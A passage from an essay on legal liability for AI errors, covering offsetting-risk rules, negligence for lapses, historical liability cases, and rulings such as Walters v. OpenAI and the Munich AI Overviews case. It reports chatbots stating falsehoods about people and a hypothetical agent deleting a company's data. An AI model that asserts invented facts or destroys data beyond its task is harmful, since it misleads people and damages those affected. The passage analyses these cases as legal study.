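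The extra damages do harm mainly because courts make mistakes. If courts never did, the doctor could avoid the damages by choosing the right treatment. Because doctors know that courts make mistakes, Porat's doctor might choose B even when it costs 150 more than A and reduces the patient's risk by only 100. The doctor might even choose a treatment that is worse for the patient if its harms are hard to prove in court. Porat suggests that this encourages unnecessary caesareans, because a vaginal birth that goes wrong often leads to a lawsuit, while the harms of a caesarean are often small or appear years later.

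For AI, the proposal would matter most when someone uses a tool that is worse than an available alternative. If a hospital carelessly picks a tool that injures 200 people per million uses over an equally cheap rival that injures 150, it adds 50 injuries. Under Porat's rule it would pay each of the 200 victims a quarter of their loss, or $25,000. If the tool replaces nurses who would have injured 600 people, the hospital has reduced the total risk and isn't negligent. Under strict liability it would pay in full in both cases. Extending Porat's subtraction to strict liability would reduce its bill to zero when the tool replaces the nurses, but the maker would then have little reason to do much better than the nurses.

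Porat expects the strongest objection to come from people who see tort law as a way of putting right a wrong between two parties. The patient has lost the use of an arm, and there was a 99% chance that treatment B would have done no harm, so they would ask why the award should shrink because somebody else was lucky. Porat answers that, before treatment, patients would prefer the smaller award, since they bear the costs of defensive medicine. That answer doesn't work for a pedestrian hit by a driver who is rushing a wounded passenger to hospital, because the pedestrian gets nothing from the driver's hurry. He therefore suggests, as a compromise, that courts subtract offsetting risks only when both risks fall on the same person. This would reduce the award to a user of the medical tool, but not to a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, however good the fleet's crash record.

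Patients and doctors probably couldn't adopt the rule by contract because, as Porat notes, courts tend to strike down agreements that limit a hospital's liability to its patients. Shmueli (2009), in *Offsetting Risks in Tort Law*, objects mainly that the rule would be difficult to put into practice. It would require courts to estimate the size of two risks, when they now need only decide which is larger. The legal philosopher Jules Coleman also rejects Porat's diagnosis, arguing in *Mistakes, Misunderstandings, and Misalignments* that Porat never properly defines "misalignment" and that, on a proper definition, none of his cases is a problem.

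Coleman's objection has some force in individual lawsuits, because a statistical benefit to strangers doesn't obviously reduce the claim of a person who loses an arm. It has less force against a regulator that charges by error rate, because the regulator isn't deciding what any particular victim is owed.

### Benefits that the maker can't charge for

Per-incident liability can also stop a worthwhile product when the maker pays for all of the harm but collects only part of the benefit. Suppose the medical tool spots measles early. A user might pay $30 for an answer that also saves the neighbours $25 by keeping an infectious child at home. The answer is worth $55 and costs $45, but the company can't charge the neighbours, so it doesn't sell the answer. The usual remedy is to subsidise the product. Reducing the maker's liability also subsidises it, but the subsidy is hidden and injured people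 pay for it.

Alicia Lai, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, argues for treating what she calls "efficient errors" more leniently. She describes several kinds in The Regulatory Review's *Encouraging Efficient Errors in AI Technologies*. Some are tolerable because the system still does better than people. Others come from real conflicts, as when a self-driving car must protect either its passenger or a pedestrian, and she would leave those to juries. Errors may also occur because a system has to try uncertain options to learn. Some "errors" only break outdated rules, such as a requirement that a self-driving car have side mirrors.

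An error that isn't worth preventing still has a victim, and someone has to bear the loss. The medical tool's 200 remaining injuries are all efficient in this sense, and strict liability led its maker to accept them. Lai has a better case for errors the system learns from, since later users and perhaps rival companies benefit. But the company keeps much of that benefit, and the early victims get none.

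Lai also rejects negligence, because victims could rarely trace an error inside an opaque system to a careless person. She would instead make each AI system a limited liability company that victims could sue directly. The company would have to carry insurance, and the people behind it would be personally liable only for egregious conduct. Makers would still face strict liability, but only up to the company's assets and insurance coverage.

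Herbert Dawid and Gerd Muehlheusser (2020), in *Smart Products*, model how liability affects the spread of a safer product over time. In their model, which uses figures from the US car market, one company is developing self-driving cars to compete with ordinary ones. Ordinary cars have 7.4 accidents per 100 cars a year, with an average cost of $39,200. The company decides each year how much to spend on safety, when to launch and what to charge. The law makes it pay a fixed share of the harm from each accident.

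If that share is above 29%, the company never develops the car. Below 29%, a larger share makes the cars safer in the long run but slows early progress, because the return on safety spending is proportional to future sales, and a company that expects to launch later and sell fewer cars spends less at first. The company that pays nothing has the safest technology for about the first eight years, and the company that pays 29% takes 20 years to overtake all the others. The company that pays nothing still invests in safety because buyers bear some of the accident costs and will pay more for a safer car.

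If the only choice is what share of the harm to charge the company, welfare in the model is highest with no liability. A negligence rule can do better. Under this rule, the company pays for every accident until its cars meet a set standard and for none afterwards, so it has a reason to meet the standard quickly. The best standard in the model is about 8.5 accidents per 100 cars a year, slightly worse than ordinary cars, partly because the model counts the value that keen buyers place on a car that drives itself.

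Dawid and Muehlheusser chose the cost of safety research to make such a threshold exist, so the 29% is not an estimate of what real companies can bear. The slowdown also depends on who pays for accidents in ordinary cars. In the model, their makers pay nothing, and buyers take account of only about $22,000 of the $39,200. If buyers bore the full cost of whatever the maker didn't pay, a change in the maker's share would change only the car's price. Self-driving cars, like the medical tool, therefore compete with a rival that doesn't pay for all its harm.

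### What happened to industries that faced heavy liability

In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball warns that tort liability could halt the software industry's dynamism. He points out that COVID vaccines, rocket launches, mobile phone towers and internet platforms all developed with legal protection from lawsuits. But legislators tend to protect technologies they already want, so these examples don't show that liability would have stopped them. Cases where liability risk changed sharply are better evidence.

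Childhood vaccines come closest to supporting the ban argument. According to the US Supreme Court's opinion in Bruesewitz v. Wyeth (2011), families filed nine product liability suits over the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Many families claimed that the vaccine had caused permanent brain damage, which later research largely failed to support. Much of the feared liability was therefore for harm that the vaccine probably hadn't caused, and improving the vaccine could not have reduced that liability.

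Congress responded in 1986 with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, which set up a compensation fund. A tax on each vaccine dose, 75 cents for each disease it prevents, pays for the fund. Families must claim from the fund before they can sue, but they don't have to show that anyone was careless or that the vaccine was defective. For injuries on an official list that appear within a set time, the law presumes that the vaccine was the cause. The fund covers medical care, lost earnings, and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The act also protects manufacturers from claims that they should have designed a vaccine differently.

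The economist Amy Finkelstein found in 2004 that three policies encouraging vaccination, including the fund, were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines. The other two policies increased demand directly, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the fund.

A similar fund for AI would keep products on sale and still pay victims, but a flat tax would charge safe and dangerous products the same amount. Strict regulation of vaccine makers partly makes up for this. The vaccine fund has compensated roughly one person per million doses in recent years, whereas the medical tool injures 200 people per million uses. A tax to cover those injuries would come to $20 a use, the same as the cost of liability.

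American manufacturers shipped about 17,800 small aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna stopped making small piston-engined planes in 1986 and blamed lawsuits. In 1994 Congress limited how long liability lasts by barring most suits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. Cessna restarted production, and shipments reached about 2,800 in 2000. This is some evidence that liability had held the industry back, but a recession, expensive fuel and a large stock of used planes had also hurt sales, and the recovery came during an economic boom.

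Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok studied the same law in 2012 and found that planes had fewer accidents once they passed the age limit. Owners and pilots seem to have become more careful when they could no longer sue the manufacturer. The same could happen with AI tools whose output users can check. But a cut-off based on age would matter less for AI, because a company can usually withdraw or update an old model, whereas Cessna couldn't recall every plane it had sold decades earlier.

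The most careful study of liability driving companies away is about medical implants. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) starts with Vitek, a maker of jaw implants that went bankrupt in 1990 after its product failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40m, while its revenue from the implants was a few thousand dollars. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and so did several other suppliers. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers.

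The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, which were at the centre of the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. The fall was much larger among American companies than among foreign ones, which had easier access to other suppliers. A general loss of interest in implants is therefore unlikely to explain it. Applications to sell new implants also fell. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they played no part in designing or making an implant, and patenting recovered four to five years later.

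DuPont wasn't paying for harm it had caused, so the case is weak evidence about a rule that charges for proven harm at a predictable price. It does show that uncertainty and legal costs can lead a supplier to drop risky customers who bring in almost no revenue. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where the same thing could happen. A company that sells a general-purpose language model might forbid medical uses if hospitals account for a tiny share of its sales. But the 1998 exemption would be harder to justify for that company, because its model writes the advice that patients receive.

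Lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves seem to have narrower effects. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. Mass litigation lasted about seven years on average. While a company was a defendant, it was about 40% less likely to seek approval for a new product in the same category. Its work in other categories didn't slow, its patenting didn't fall, and its rate of new products recovered after the litigation ended. Devices introduced during or after the litigation were less likely to be linked to deaths and injuries. This data wouldn't show the effect on companies that gave up before they had a product to sue over, and AI has many small companies that might give up that early.

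Across manufacturing, liability may even encourage research. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American companies in the 1980s and found that those with higher liability costs generally did more research. The average level of liability was associated with a 15% increase in research relative to company size, but very high levels reduced innovation. The study compared companies at one time, so differences between industries may explain some of the pattern. If the pattern is causal, the effect of per-incident liability on an AI company depends on how large its liability bill is relative to its sales, and nobody has good data on that yet.

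## Is it negligent to run a system that is known to make mistakes?

The maker of the medical advice tool spends $25m a year on precautions, which is all the economic model requires, and still expects about 200 serious injuries next year. Under the simple version of negligence, it owes the injured people nothing. But real negligence cases often focus on a single moment, such as the second in which a driver looked away from the road. A court that judged the tool this way would ask whether a sensible adviser would have told this particular patient to stay at home with chest pain. A sensible adviser would not have, and the answer would be much the same for the other 199 patients, so the company would owe as much as under strict liability.

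### How courts treat a careful person's lapse

Nobody carries out every precaution every time. A nurse who checks the labels on 10,000 syringes will eventually misread one, and paying a second nurse to recheck every label may cost more than it is worth. Grady (1994), in *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error*, calls such failures compliance errors. Courts rarely excuse them. The nurse should have read the label correctly and did not, so the hospital or its insurer pays, even if most nurses make more than one such mistake in 10,000. For precautions like this, negligence is strict liability in practice. The doctrine of res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself") makes negligence stricter still, because it lets a jury infer carelessness from certain kinds of accident.

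*Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents* (Cooter and Porat, 2014) illustrates the problem with the example of a motorist driving from San Francisco to Los Angeles without cruise control. The speed limit is 70 miles per hour, which is also the reasonable speed. The driver aims for 65, but the car's speed inevitably varies. The driver has an accident at 73 that would not have happened at 70 or below. A court would find the driver negligent, although the driver never chose to drive that fast.

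The driver did choose the target speed, how often to glance at the speedometer, and whether to sleep well the night before. Cooter and Porat call these choices second-order precaution, because they change the odds of a bad moment. The speed at the moment of the accident is first-order precaution, because it affects the accident directly. Write x₁ for first-order precaution, x₂ for second-order precaution and x₁* for the level of care the law demands. The driver controls x₂, and x₁ is then a random draw. The chance of a lapse is

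P(x₁ < x₁* | x₂)

which falls as x₂ rises. Aiming for 60 moves the whole spread of speeds down, and checking the speedometer more often narrows it. Ordinary negligence makes the driver pay whenever x₁ is below x₁* and the shortfall causes harm, whatever x₂ was.

There are exceptions. A Minnesota jury cleared a police officer who ran into the back of a car while hanging up a radio microphone, and the appeal court let the verdict stand. Many courts also go easier on people who make a poor choice in a sudden emergency they didn't cause. The exception that matters most for AI concerns doctors. Courts seldom question a doctor's decision to perform a caesarean if the doctor prepared properly, but they seldom excuse a doctor who carries out the delivery badly. In *Powell v. Kleinman*, a California appeal court threw out a claim that doctors should have tested a patient's spine earlier, because that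 was a matter of judgement, but allowed a claim that they had decided on an MRI scan and then failed to do one.

About 80% of 191,082 American malpractice claims from 1991 to 2005 concerned execution and 20% concerned judgement, by Cooter and Porat's rough count. This fits their theory that courts quietly excuse well-prepared judgements, but they acknowledge that the reason could also be that a sponge left inside a patient is easier to prove than a bad decision.

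### A defence for lapses

Cooter and Porat would let defendants escape liability for a lapse by proving that their second-order precaution was reasonable. The burden of proof matters a lot here, because a court can't tell how well a driver slept or how a doctor prepared unless somebody kept a record.

| Rule | Does the defendant have a reason to keep records? | Likely level of care |
|---|---|---|
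| The victim proves the lapse, and the defendant has no defence | No, because preparation is irrelevant | Often too high |
| The victim must prove both the lapse and poor preparation | No, because records could only help the victim | Too low |
| The victim proves the lapse, and the defendant can answer by proving good preparation | Yes, if records cost less than the liability they avoid | Right, if the court sets the right standard |

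A defendant can take too much care under the ordinary rule because extra care both prevents some accidents and makes a court less likely to find fault with those that still happen. The second effect saves the defendant money but does not benefit society.

American courts have applied three rules to exploding soda bottles. In the early twentieth century, an injured customer had to prove that the bottler's quality control was poor, and few could. Courts then began to infer negligence from the explosion, so the bottler had to prove that its checks were good. Later, most states made the bottler pay for injuries from a defective bottle however good its checks were. Cooter and Porat favor something like the second rule for lapses.

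If courts treat each harmful answer from the medical tool as a negligent lapse, the maker spends $25m a year on care and pays $20m in damages, for a total of $45m. With a lapse defence, it pays no damages but might spend $1m documenting its care, so its yearly cost falls to $26m. It spends the same amount on preventing errors in both cases, but the defence shifts the $20m of remaining harm to the victims, so the maker can charge less and will sell more.

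Whether more sales are a good thing depends on the product. Cooter and Porat favour the defence for doctors, whose work benefits people who don't pay for it, and oppose it for drivers, who endanger strangers. By that reasoning, the maker of a self-driving car shouldn't have the defence. The medical tool is harder to classify, since most of the people it hurts are its users, few of whom know the risk.

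The defence also corrects a bias in the choice of precautions. In one of their examples, precaution A costs 100 and leaves 300 of expected harm, all from human lapses. Precaution B costs 120 and leaves 350, all from natural causes. A is better for society because its total cost is 400, against 470 for B. But an injurer who is liable for harm from lapses and not from natural causes pays 400 with A and 120 with B, so it chooses B. With the defence, A costs the injurer only 100, so it chooses A.

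Causation is the biggest difficulty, and Cooter and Porat admit that they have no general solution to it. If tiredness raises a driver's chance of a lapse that causes an accident from 3% to 4%, three-quarters of such accidents would have happened anyway, so a court that requires better-than-even proof will never hold the driver liable for being tired. The 400 victims of the under-spending company faced the same problem. A court could award a quarter of the damages, or charge repeat defendants for their excess harm. The simplest answer, which Cooter and Porat consider workable, is to presume that poor preparation caused the accident. Courts would also have to separate lapses, which the defence covers, from deliberate carelessness, which it does not. This is difficult because a driver who was reaching for a cassette on the floor will also say that his foot slipped.

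### One answer or the whole system?

The model of lapses describes a chatbot better than it describes a driver. A language model usually produces an answer by sampling from a probability distribution, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a dangerous one the next. The developer's training, testing and monitoring are second-order precautions that affect that distribution. But no one at the company is acting when the chatbot gives its answer, so no employee has a lapse.

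A court can treat the tool's answer as the company's own act, as it would if an employee had given it. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, however well they trained them, so every careless answer would count as negligence by the company. Alternatively, the court can treat the tool as a machine and examine only the conduct of the people who built, tested and maintained it. A victim would then have to prove poor preparation, often without access to the records. Cooter and Porat expect this rule to produce too little care.

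The choice of liability rule also affects whether companies replace people with software. Cooter and Porat imagine a city choosing between a police officer and a traffic light at a junction. The officer keeps traffic moving better but sometimes lapses, and the city pays when that happens. If the light fails, the city can argue that it used the best technology available. So the city may install the light even where the officer would do more good. A hospital choosing between nurses and a chatbot could face the same incentive, although it is weaker because few injured patients sue.

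A developer should be able to prove good preparation fairly cheaply because it already has test results and logs, whereas the motorist would have to buy a recording device. A developer can also find the same mistake many times over. Knowing that some unidentified answers will be wrong is like knowing that nurses sometimes misread labels. But a developer that has known for three months that its tool gives the wrong dose of one drug, and hasn't fixed it, has made a decision, and no lapse defence should cover that.

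Negligence has never required care to eliminate risk. Some lawyers still doubt that it can handle AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. The objection is stronger if it is about who bears the remaining harm, since a stranger whose files an agent deletes never agreed to bear it.

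### Walters v. OpenAI

The clearest American ruling on whether it is negligent to run a system that is expected to make errors comes from the Georgia case mentioned earlier, in which the court worried that liability for every error would stop OpenAI from operating. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT made up an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from the foundation. Riehl sat on the foundation's board, knew that ChatGPT invented things, and had seen its warnings. Walters sued OpenAI, although Riehl had established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

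In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three separate grounds. It held that the output wasn't defamatory because a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. It also held that Walters had failed to show fault. Finally, it held that he could not recover damages, because he had admitted in his deposition that he suffered no actual loss and he did not qualify for other kinds of damages.

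Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product that it knew would produce falsehoods. The court, as quoted in Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, replied that no case makes a publisher negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he had none. OpenAI's expert testified that its efforts to reduce errors were industry-leading, and Walters did not rebut that testimony. As a public figure, Walters also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, and OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors weakened that claim too.

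In Cooter and Porat's terms, the court judged second-order precaution and put the burden of proof on the victim. The principle seems right, since a hospital isn't negligent for opening even though it knows its nurses will misread labels. But the ruling doesn't show that OpenAI's error rate was acceptable, because nobody asked the court to decide that. A claimant who could show that a rival made a third as many errors for the same money would have a different case.

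Goldman, a law professor, thinks little can be learned from such a weak case, but that two parts of it could matter later. If warnings about errors are enough to defeat a defamation claim, all suits of this kind will fail, since every chatbot carries such warnings. Measuring care by industry practice also favours OpenAI, which largely sets that practice. Nataly Tedone, a solicitor writing about the ruling on the media-law blog Inforrm (2026), expects warnings to become a weaker defence as people come to trust AI more. She adds that English law requires proof of serious harm to reputation, so a claim over a falsehood shown to one reader who disbelieved it would probably fail there too.

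### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

A German court reached a very different result a year later. In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's own autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview, the summary above Google's search results, described the publisher as a scam, listing subscription traps, unreachable customer service and frequent changes of name. It also advised people not to pay unjustified bills. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies, and one of the sources it linked to was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

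The publisher and a related company sent Google a lawyer's letter on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints at that address and pointed them to an online form. They filled it in, but a search on 10 February still produced a similar summary. On 28 May the Regional Court of Munich I (LG München I, 2026) granted most of the injunction they had asked for.

German courts had treated search engines leniently until then, because a search engine just helps people find what others have written. Its operator has to act only once somebody points out an obvious violation. The Munich judges held that the summary was Google's own statement, because the AI had organised the material in its own words and included connections that none of the linked pages made. Google had chosen to offer the system, controlled its algorithms, and could have checked the summary against the pages it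 was based on. If Google were not responsible, the publishers would have had nobody to sue, since no other website had published the accusation.

Google argued that users know AI answers can be wrong and can follow the links. The court compared the summary to a newspaper headline, which can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it, and said the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. The searchers were in a different position from Riehl, who knew that ChatGPT invented things and quickly found the mistake. Google also said at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence, and the court gave the point no weight.

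The ruling is a little narrower than commentators suggest when they describe it as making Google liable for whatever its AI writes. The judges left open whether Google must check a summary only after somebody complains, because these publishers had complained twice. They also refused to ban two of the statements, including a claim that the publisher worked with a debt collector. They didn't consider that claim damaging enough to make Google prove it true, and the publishers hadn't proved it false.

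The remedy matters even more, because a person can get an injunction against a wrongful interference under German law without showing fault, as LG München I noted. The claimant needs an unlawful statement and a risk that it will be repeated. That risk remained here because Google had changed its summary but had not signed a binding promise to pay a penalty if the claims came back. Damages for the same injury require intent or negligence, and proof of a loss. The publishers didn't ask for damages, so the court never decided whether Google had been careless. The court's remark that Google could have compared the summary with the sources would probably help the publishers if they sued for damages, especially for the period after their first letter.

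Obeying an order not to repeat particular claims about two companies also costs much less than having to pay for every false summary. Google can block or correct the summaries for those searches, and by the time of the ruling it was already showing one that told users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. If Google breaks the order, it faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, payable to the state. A German court can impose the fine only if the company was at fault for the breach, so the care Google took becomes relevant when the order is enforced.

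The injunction took effect at once. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google would appeal and that it regards the case as about "specific and narrow errors". No appeal decision had appeared by early December 2026. *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (Techdirt, 2026) raises a version of the ban argument, pointing out that Google could drop its summaries in Germany, but a chatbot company has nothing else to sell and might leave the country.

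Other German courts may rule differently. Four days after the Munich ruling, a regional court in Berlin (LG Berlin II, 2026) refused an injunction to a perfume company that objected to AI-generated content about imitations of its scents. The Berlin case concerned trade mark and unfair competition law, so the two decisions don't directly conflict.

### Other false statements by chatbots

A case against Air Canada comes closest to a damages ruling on a chatbot error. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The policy on the airline's website did not allow claims after travel. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's attempt to blame the chatbot, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and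 awarded Moffatt C$650.88, plus interest and fees.

The tribunal held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It inferred this almost entirely from the wrong answer, without considering how often the chatbot was wrong or how the airline had tested it. This is compliance error applied to software, and it suggests that a company with good records should bring them to court. Such a rule makes sense for a company's statements about its own prices, which it can check easily, but it would be more demanding for a tool that answers medical questions from strangers.

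American claimants since Walters have had stronger facts. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview stating that the state's attorney general was suing it. The company alleges that customers read this, believed it and cancelled contracts, and seeks more than $100m. If it can prove this, it would overcome two of the three grounds on which Walters lost, leaving fault as the main issue.

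Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 after its AI falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled that August and made him an adviser on political bias in AI. He then sued Google over other false statements by its AI. In November 2025 Google asked the court to dismiss that case, arguing among other things that he had not identified anyone the statements misled. No American defamation case over AI output had reached a jury by the end of 2025, and settlements like Meta's don't decide whether the company was at fault.

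### What jurors do with error rates

If these cases reach juries, the jurors may not draw the distinctions that lawyers draw. In an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in 2025, more than 1,300 American adults judged an imaginary radiologist whom a patient had sued for missing a brain bleed or a cancer. In the brain-bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved. When an AI had also missed the bleed, 50% did, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI had spotted the bleed, about 73% did.

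Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. Those told that half of its alarms were false were more forgiving of a radiologist who had overruled it, and those told that it rarely missed anything were more forgiving of one who had agreed with it. These effects were weaker in the cancer case. Jurors can evidently use an error rate when judging a single mistake, at least one made by a person. If they don't hear the rate, a radiologist has a legal reason to go along with the AI's alarms even when they are probably false.

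*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) examined how jurors respond when AI causes harm. Each of 199 Americans read two of four stories, which included a scam using a cloned voice and an AI system that deleted a company's data. They divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story.

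The researchers then explained that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 cases where a participant had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim. One could have expected all of it to go to the company that deployed the AI, as an employee's share would. In Pennsylvania, for example, a court added an employee's 19% of the fault to the employer's 45%, and the 64% total took the employer over the threshold for paying the whole award.

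Much of that was simple rescaling, with everyone's share growing in proportion. In 26 cases, the user's or the victim's share grew more than rescaling would explain. One participant began with 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI, and ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user. In a state that deducts the victim's own share, a victim with a $100,000 injury would then receive $75,000 instead of $90,000. In the few states where any fault by the victim defeats the claim, the victim would get nothing either way.

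Telling participants how the law would turn their percentages into money rarely changed which side of such a threshold they chose. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making a careless deployer or user liable for everything the victim is owed, which would help when the person who used the AI has no money. It wouldn't help when blame shifts to the victim, because courts subtract the victim's share first. The participants also decided alone and online, while real jurors argue with each other and hear from lawyers, so the percentages may not carry over to a courtroom.

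### Should AI developers be judged like doctors?

Negligence law is already more lenient toward some professions. In an ordinary case, jurors ask what a reasonable person would have done, and they can find a whole industry careless. In a medical malpractice case, they usually ask only whether the doctor departed from the customary practice of competent doctors. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) considers whether the people who build AI models should have the same protection.

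Choi, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, would give it to an occupation that meets three conditions. The work has to depend on judgements that experts legitimately disagree about, those judgements have to carry a high risk of bad outcomes, and society has to need the service. He has argued that ordinary software development qualifies. AI clearly meets the second condition. He is less sure about the first, because much of the discretion in building a modern model lies in early steps such as choosing the learning algorithm and the training data. He expects experts to agree more over time about how to do those steps well.

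In 2024 he mainly doubted whether AI met the third condition. If AI isn't yet essential, discouraging it does less harm, so he recommended strict liability for the time being. Later, he would have courts apply the malpractice standard to matters of real professional judgement, and ordinary reasonable care wherever experts had settled on a baseline. Nguyen and colleagues report that almost half of American adults had used generative AI chatbots by June 2026. By his reasoning, that weakens the case for strict liability, although wide use doesn't make a service essential. The Munich judges thought Google's summaries were convenient but unnecessary, because ordinary search results already make the internet usable.

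The malpractice standard would help in AI cases by focusing attention on how the developer worked rather than on a single bad answer, and by sparing jurors from second-guessing technical choices they may not understand. But medicine has hundreds of thousands of doctors, professional bodies and a long record of which treatments work. Only a handful of companies build the leading AI models, and their customary practice may be whatever suits them commercially.

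Kalai and colleagues describe popular tests that reward guessing. A developer that trained its model to do well on them was following custom, which would strongly support its defence under the malpractice standard. American courts rejected this defence for ordinary businesses in 1932, in a case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. The owners were liable even though few tugs carried radios at the time. A jury applying ordinary reasonable care could likewise find a developer negligent for teaching its model to guess, if the victim could show that a more cautious model would have declined to answer.

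## Can a product be defective because it fails too often?

A victim who can't show that the developer was careless can sue over the product instead, but must then prove that it was defective. Lawyers have traditionally recognised two main kinds of defect, and a wrong answer from an AI system fits neither well.

### Bad units and bad designs

A manufacturing defect is a fault that makes one unit different from the rest. If one bicycle in a batch leaves the factory with a cracked fork, the maker pays for the rider's injuries no matter how carefully it inspected the batch. A design defect affects every unit, and American courts usually test for one by asking whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger enough to justify its cost.

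Every user of the medical advice tool gets an identical copy that works as its developer built it, yet about one answer in 5,000 seriously harms someone. If a court treats each harmful answer as a defective unit, the developer must compensate all 200 victims. If it examines the design instead, the victims must show that a better design was available.

The earlier cost figures illustrate what victims would have to prove. A company that spends $10m a year on care and harms 400 people has a poor design, because another $15m would prevent $20m of harm. Victims rarely have such figures. For a language model, the alternative design might be a differently trained version that nobody has built.

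Models make different mistakes, so if there are several good ones on the market, almost any victim can find one that answers their question correctly, even if that model gives worse advice overall. A court that compared the tool's answer with a rival model's answer to the same question would therefore find a defect behind almost every error. Comparing overall records avoids this problem, but then the court has to decide how bad a record must be for the product to count as defective.

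European law has one test for all defects. Under a 1985 directive, which the UK implemented through the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The court decides what level of safety that is, and it may be higher or lower than people actually expect. The maker has a "development risk" defence if scientific knowledge at the time of sale was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect.

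### Infected blood

In the late 1980s some patients in Britain caught hepatitis C from donated blood. For much of that time nobody could screen donations, because scientists either hadn't discovered the virus or had no test for it. In the High Court case *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), 114 infected people sued the authorities that had supplied the blood, without alleging negligence.

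Mr Justice Burton held that patients were entitled to expect clean blood. Doctors knew about the risk of infection, but nobody had warned the public. He rejected the authorities' argument that the public could expect only reasonable precautions because all donated blood carried a small, unavoidable risk. He called an infected bag a "non-standard" product because it differed from what the supplier meant to provide. It didn't matter that the authorities couldn't have avoided the infection, or that they had a duty to keep supplying hospitals.

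He also rejected the development risk defence. Once a supplier knows that some bags carry an infection, it can't use the defence on the ground that it couldn't tell which ones. If it goes on supplying blood, it has to accept responsibility for the injuries, through insurance or otherwise. According to Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament, the government chose not to appeal, partly to spare the claimants more uncertainty.

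AI developers are in much the same position as the blood authorities, because they know that some answers will be wrong but not which ones. If the law treats a wrong answer like an infected bag of blood, the developer pays for every harmful answer and has no defence, which is per-incident liability. But the ruling supports that rule less strongly than it appears to, because Burton also found that the authorities could have reduced infections with indirect tests from March 1988. They would therefore have lost even if he had taken avoidability into account.

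### Hip implants and their ten-year record

Later English judges moved away from Burton's approach in a series of cases about artificial hips. Anthony Wilkes received one in January 2007, and its steel stem snapped three years later. In *Wilkes v Depuy International Ltd* (High Court, 2016), his expert said the stem broke because a screw thread cut into its neck concentrated the stress there. The thread was useful only with a ceramic ball, and Wilkes had a metal one.

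The manufacturer, DePuy, had tested similar stems for 10 million loading cycles, twice as many as the official standard required, and under a heavier load. The stems rarely broke, and nobody could predict which ones would. Wilkes had the same kind of stem in his other hip, and it was still intact after seven years.

Mr Justice Hickinbottom ruled against Wilkes. He held that no effective medical product is absolutely safe, so a court may need to weigh a product's risk against its benefits and consider how easily, and at what cost, the maker could have reduced that risk. He thought sorting products rigidly into standard and non-standard was unnecessary and potentially dangerous. He also said a regulator's approval could be powerful evidence that a product was safe enough.

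Two years later, in *Gee & Ors v Depuy International Ltd* (2018), the High Court decided a much larger group's claims against DePuy over a different hip implant, in which a metal ball moved inside a metal liner. Such joints shed tiny metal particles, which in a minority of patients damage the surrounding tissue, so that surgeons have to operate again to replace the implant. The 312 claimants, who had 341 of these hips between them, argued mainly that the tendency to cause this reaction was itself the defect.

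Mrs Justice Andrews rejected that argument because every metal-on-metal hip sheds particles, so every one would be defective and any patient who had the reaction would win automatically. She held that the defect must be whatever raises the risk above the level the public is entitled to expect. She still sympathised with Burton's result, since the benefits of clean blood have little bearing on the safety of contaminated blood.

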